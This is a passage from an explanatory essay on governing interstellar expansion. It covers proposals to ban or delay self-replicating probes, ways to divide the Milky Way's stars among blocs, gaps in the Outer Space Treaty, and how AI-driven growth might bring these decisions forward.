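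It would be hard to ban interstellar probes while allowing replicators within the solar system. The same editorial promotes self-copying machines as a way to industrialise the Moon quickly. A machine that can turn lunar rock into factories already does much of what an interstellar replicator must do. Inspectors would have to let thousands of these machines operate while ensuring that nobody ever attached one to a starship.

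Hanson predicts in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that governments will want a ban for a different reason. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have kept growing and people often want more regulation of global problems. That government might control economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony could abandon these controls, outcompete industries at home and lower the standing of the people in charge, so the authorities might forbid colonies too distant to control. This would put humanity at a disadvantage against any expanding aliens, but Hanson thinks rulers would care little about a meeting perhaps a billion years away.

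Hanson's prediction extrapolates from a political trend on one planet, and that trend could reverse. But it identifies a motive that Armstrong and Sandberg give less weight. They expect a dominant power to respond to would-be colonists by settling the universe first, whereas Hanson expects it to keep everyone at home.

Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) makes the fullest recent case against expansion, and Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022) summarises and answers it. Deudney supports space science, and satellites that monitor arms treaties and the environment, but opposes military expansion, large-scale mining and colonies on other worlds. He fears that colonies would fight one another and Earth, that someone would turn asteroids into weapons, and that colonists might evolve into beings hostile to humanity. An outside enemy might also push even a democratic world government towards tyranny.

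Crawford agrees that expansion without a common government would be dangerous, but thinks people should build one rather than give up the colonies. He proposes a federation in which each colony runs its own affairs and a higher level handles only what the colonies cannot manage alone. The United States is an example of how such a system can grow. It began with 13 states and added 37 more under a constitution that guaranteed them a republican government. Crawford acknowledges the Civil War, but argues that the states would have fought many more wars with each other without the federation.

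Crawford compares message travel times to show that a federation could cover the Solar System. In 1787, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. A radio message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto. The comparison fails for other stars, because a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest one. Crawford's federation could therefore license or forbid launches from the Solar System, but it could not govern distant colonies the way Washington governs Hawaii.

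Deudney told Crawford that he wants to postpone expansion for at least several centuries, not for ever, which is a much easier goal. A ban has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years if its chance of failing each year is about one in 2,800. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of failing must be below one in nine million. One successful breach could be enough to end it, and a reader of Hanson's essay pointed out that people escape even from North Korea. Crawford objects that postponement might make humanity miss its opportunity to establish itself beyond Earth, and that its survival may eventually depend on doing so.

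A permanent ban would also be a form of lock-in. It would leave nearly all the stars unused, and the government that enforced it would have to remain in power for as long as anyone could build a probe.

### Dividing the stars

If whoever reaches a star system first gets to keep it, everyone has a reason to launch early. An enforceable agreement that assigns the systems beforehand would remove that reason.

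MacAskill's essay for Forethought discusses dividing the stars by finders keepers, which favours the powerful, by auction, which favours the rich, or by an agreed principle. In the example below, three blocs divide the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. Bloc A has 80 per cent of the launch capacity, 50 per cent of the wealth and 10 per cent of the people. Bloc B has 20 per cent of the launch capacity, 40 per cent of the wealth and 30 per cent of the people. Bloc C has no launch capacity, 10 per cent of the wealth and 60 per cent of the people.

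| Method | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 200 billion stars | 50 billion | none |
| Auction, with all wealth spent on bids | 125 billion | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| Equal share for each person | 25 billion | 75 billion | 150 billion |

First come, first served needs no court or government to assign the stars, but it leaves Bloc C with nothing. An auction removes the advantage of speed and raises money that could compensate the losing bidders, but it would give Bloc A half the galaxy regardless of how Bloc A became rich.

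Equal shares would give each of today's eight billion people about 30 stars in the Milky Way, plus two whole galaxies beyond it. This leaves out everyone born later, which makes it less fair than it sounds. If people could sell their shares, the equal division might not last, because many would probably trade a distant galaxy for a better life now. The outcome would then move towards that of an auction. If they could not sell, they would have to keep stars they might not want while others had a use for them. Any method that depends on an agreed principle also faces MacAskill's objection that the principle may be wrong.

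A more cautious agreement could divide only a small part of the galaxy at first. One per cent of the Milky Way is 2.5 billion stars, enough for every bloc to try out its ideas for a very long time. The parties would have to guard the other 99 per cent against settlers until they agreed what to do with it.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty bans states from claiming territory, so a state can't gain ownership by arriving first, at least of land. As Haqq-Misra explains, a state gains no claim to a world by discovering it, landing on it first or living there for a long time. Article I also calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind" and gives every state free access.

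States may still use what they find. The United States and Luxembourg have passed laws that let companies extract resources in space, on the view that mining is not appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have required states to share such resources fairly under an international authority, but no state able to launch spacecraft has ratified it. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, deals mainly with the safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact of satellites and other space services.

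Self-copying probes could make the distinction between territory and property almost meaningless. Owners keep whatever they build in space, so if a probe turned every asteroid around a star into factories, its owner would have nearly everything useful there without holding any territory. Lawyers could argue that using a whole system this way amounts to appropriation, but the Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much a state may use.

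The treaty's failure to cover copies also makes liability unclear. Article VII makes a state liable for damage by objects launched from its territory, but a tenth-generation probe would leave from an asteroid, thousands of years after the original launch. A court would have to decide whether the probe counts as part of that launch or as a new object that no state has launched. Even the first probe could cause a dispute if a company based in one country launched it from another, because the company's home government would have to supervise the probe while the government of the launch site would be liable for damage.

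Parts of the treaty could help slow a race. Under Article XI, states agree to share information about their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible", and Article XII allows them to inspect one another's installations on other worlds. No state has tested the right of inspection, and Haqq-Misra notes that governments might cite security as a reason to withhold information. A state can also withdraw from the treaty with one year's notice, which is far too short a delay to protect a thousand-year debate.

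### How soon could the choice arise?

People who expect AI to transform industry think decisions about launching probes could come this century. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They write that many decisions would then arrive in quick succession, including decisions about races for resources in space. MacAskill's essay for Forethought adds that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon afterwards, because launching probes takes little energy.

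MacAskill's argument depends on several uncertain steps. In August 2025 he cited a Metaculus forecast of a 77 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2045. By July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. He also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would cause explosive growth in technology and industry. Some people who work on space governance predict that construction of a Dyson swarm will start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years.

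These dates depend heavily on how quickly machines in space could multiply. To grow from 1,000 tons of equipment to a swarm with half the mass of Mercury, an industry must double about 57 times. This would take less than five years if it doubled every month, about 57 years if it doubled every year, and about 1,300 years at the world economy's present growth of about 3 per cent a year. The faster schedules do not account for waste heat or shortages of rare materials.

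Critics reply that most of the necessary machines do not exist. Small teams with little money study separate pieces, such as extracting metal from asteroids or beaming power through space, and nobody has combined them into a factory that runs without people. AI might develop the missing machines quickly, but it would still have to build and test them.

If industry in space grows very fast, competition to launch the first interstellar probes may be decided inside the Solar System. An industry that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large as a rival that started a year later. Its owner might then be able to stop everyone else's launches and delay its own for as long as it liked. With yearly doubling, the same lead would make it only twice as large. Rivals with similar machines would also have a strong reason to start at once, so the leader might never get a full year's lead.
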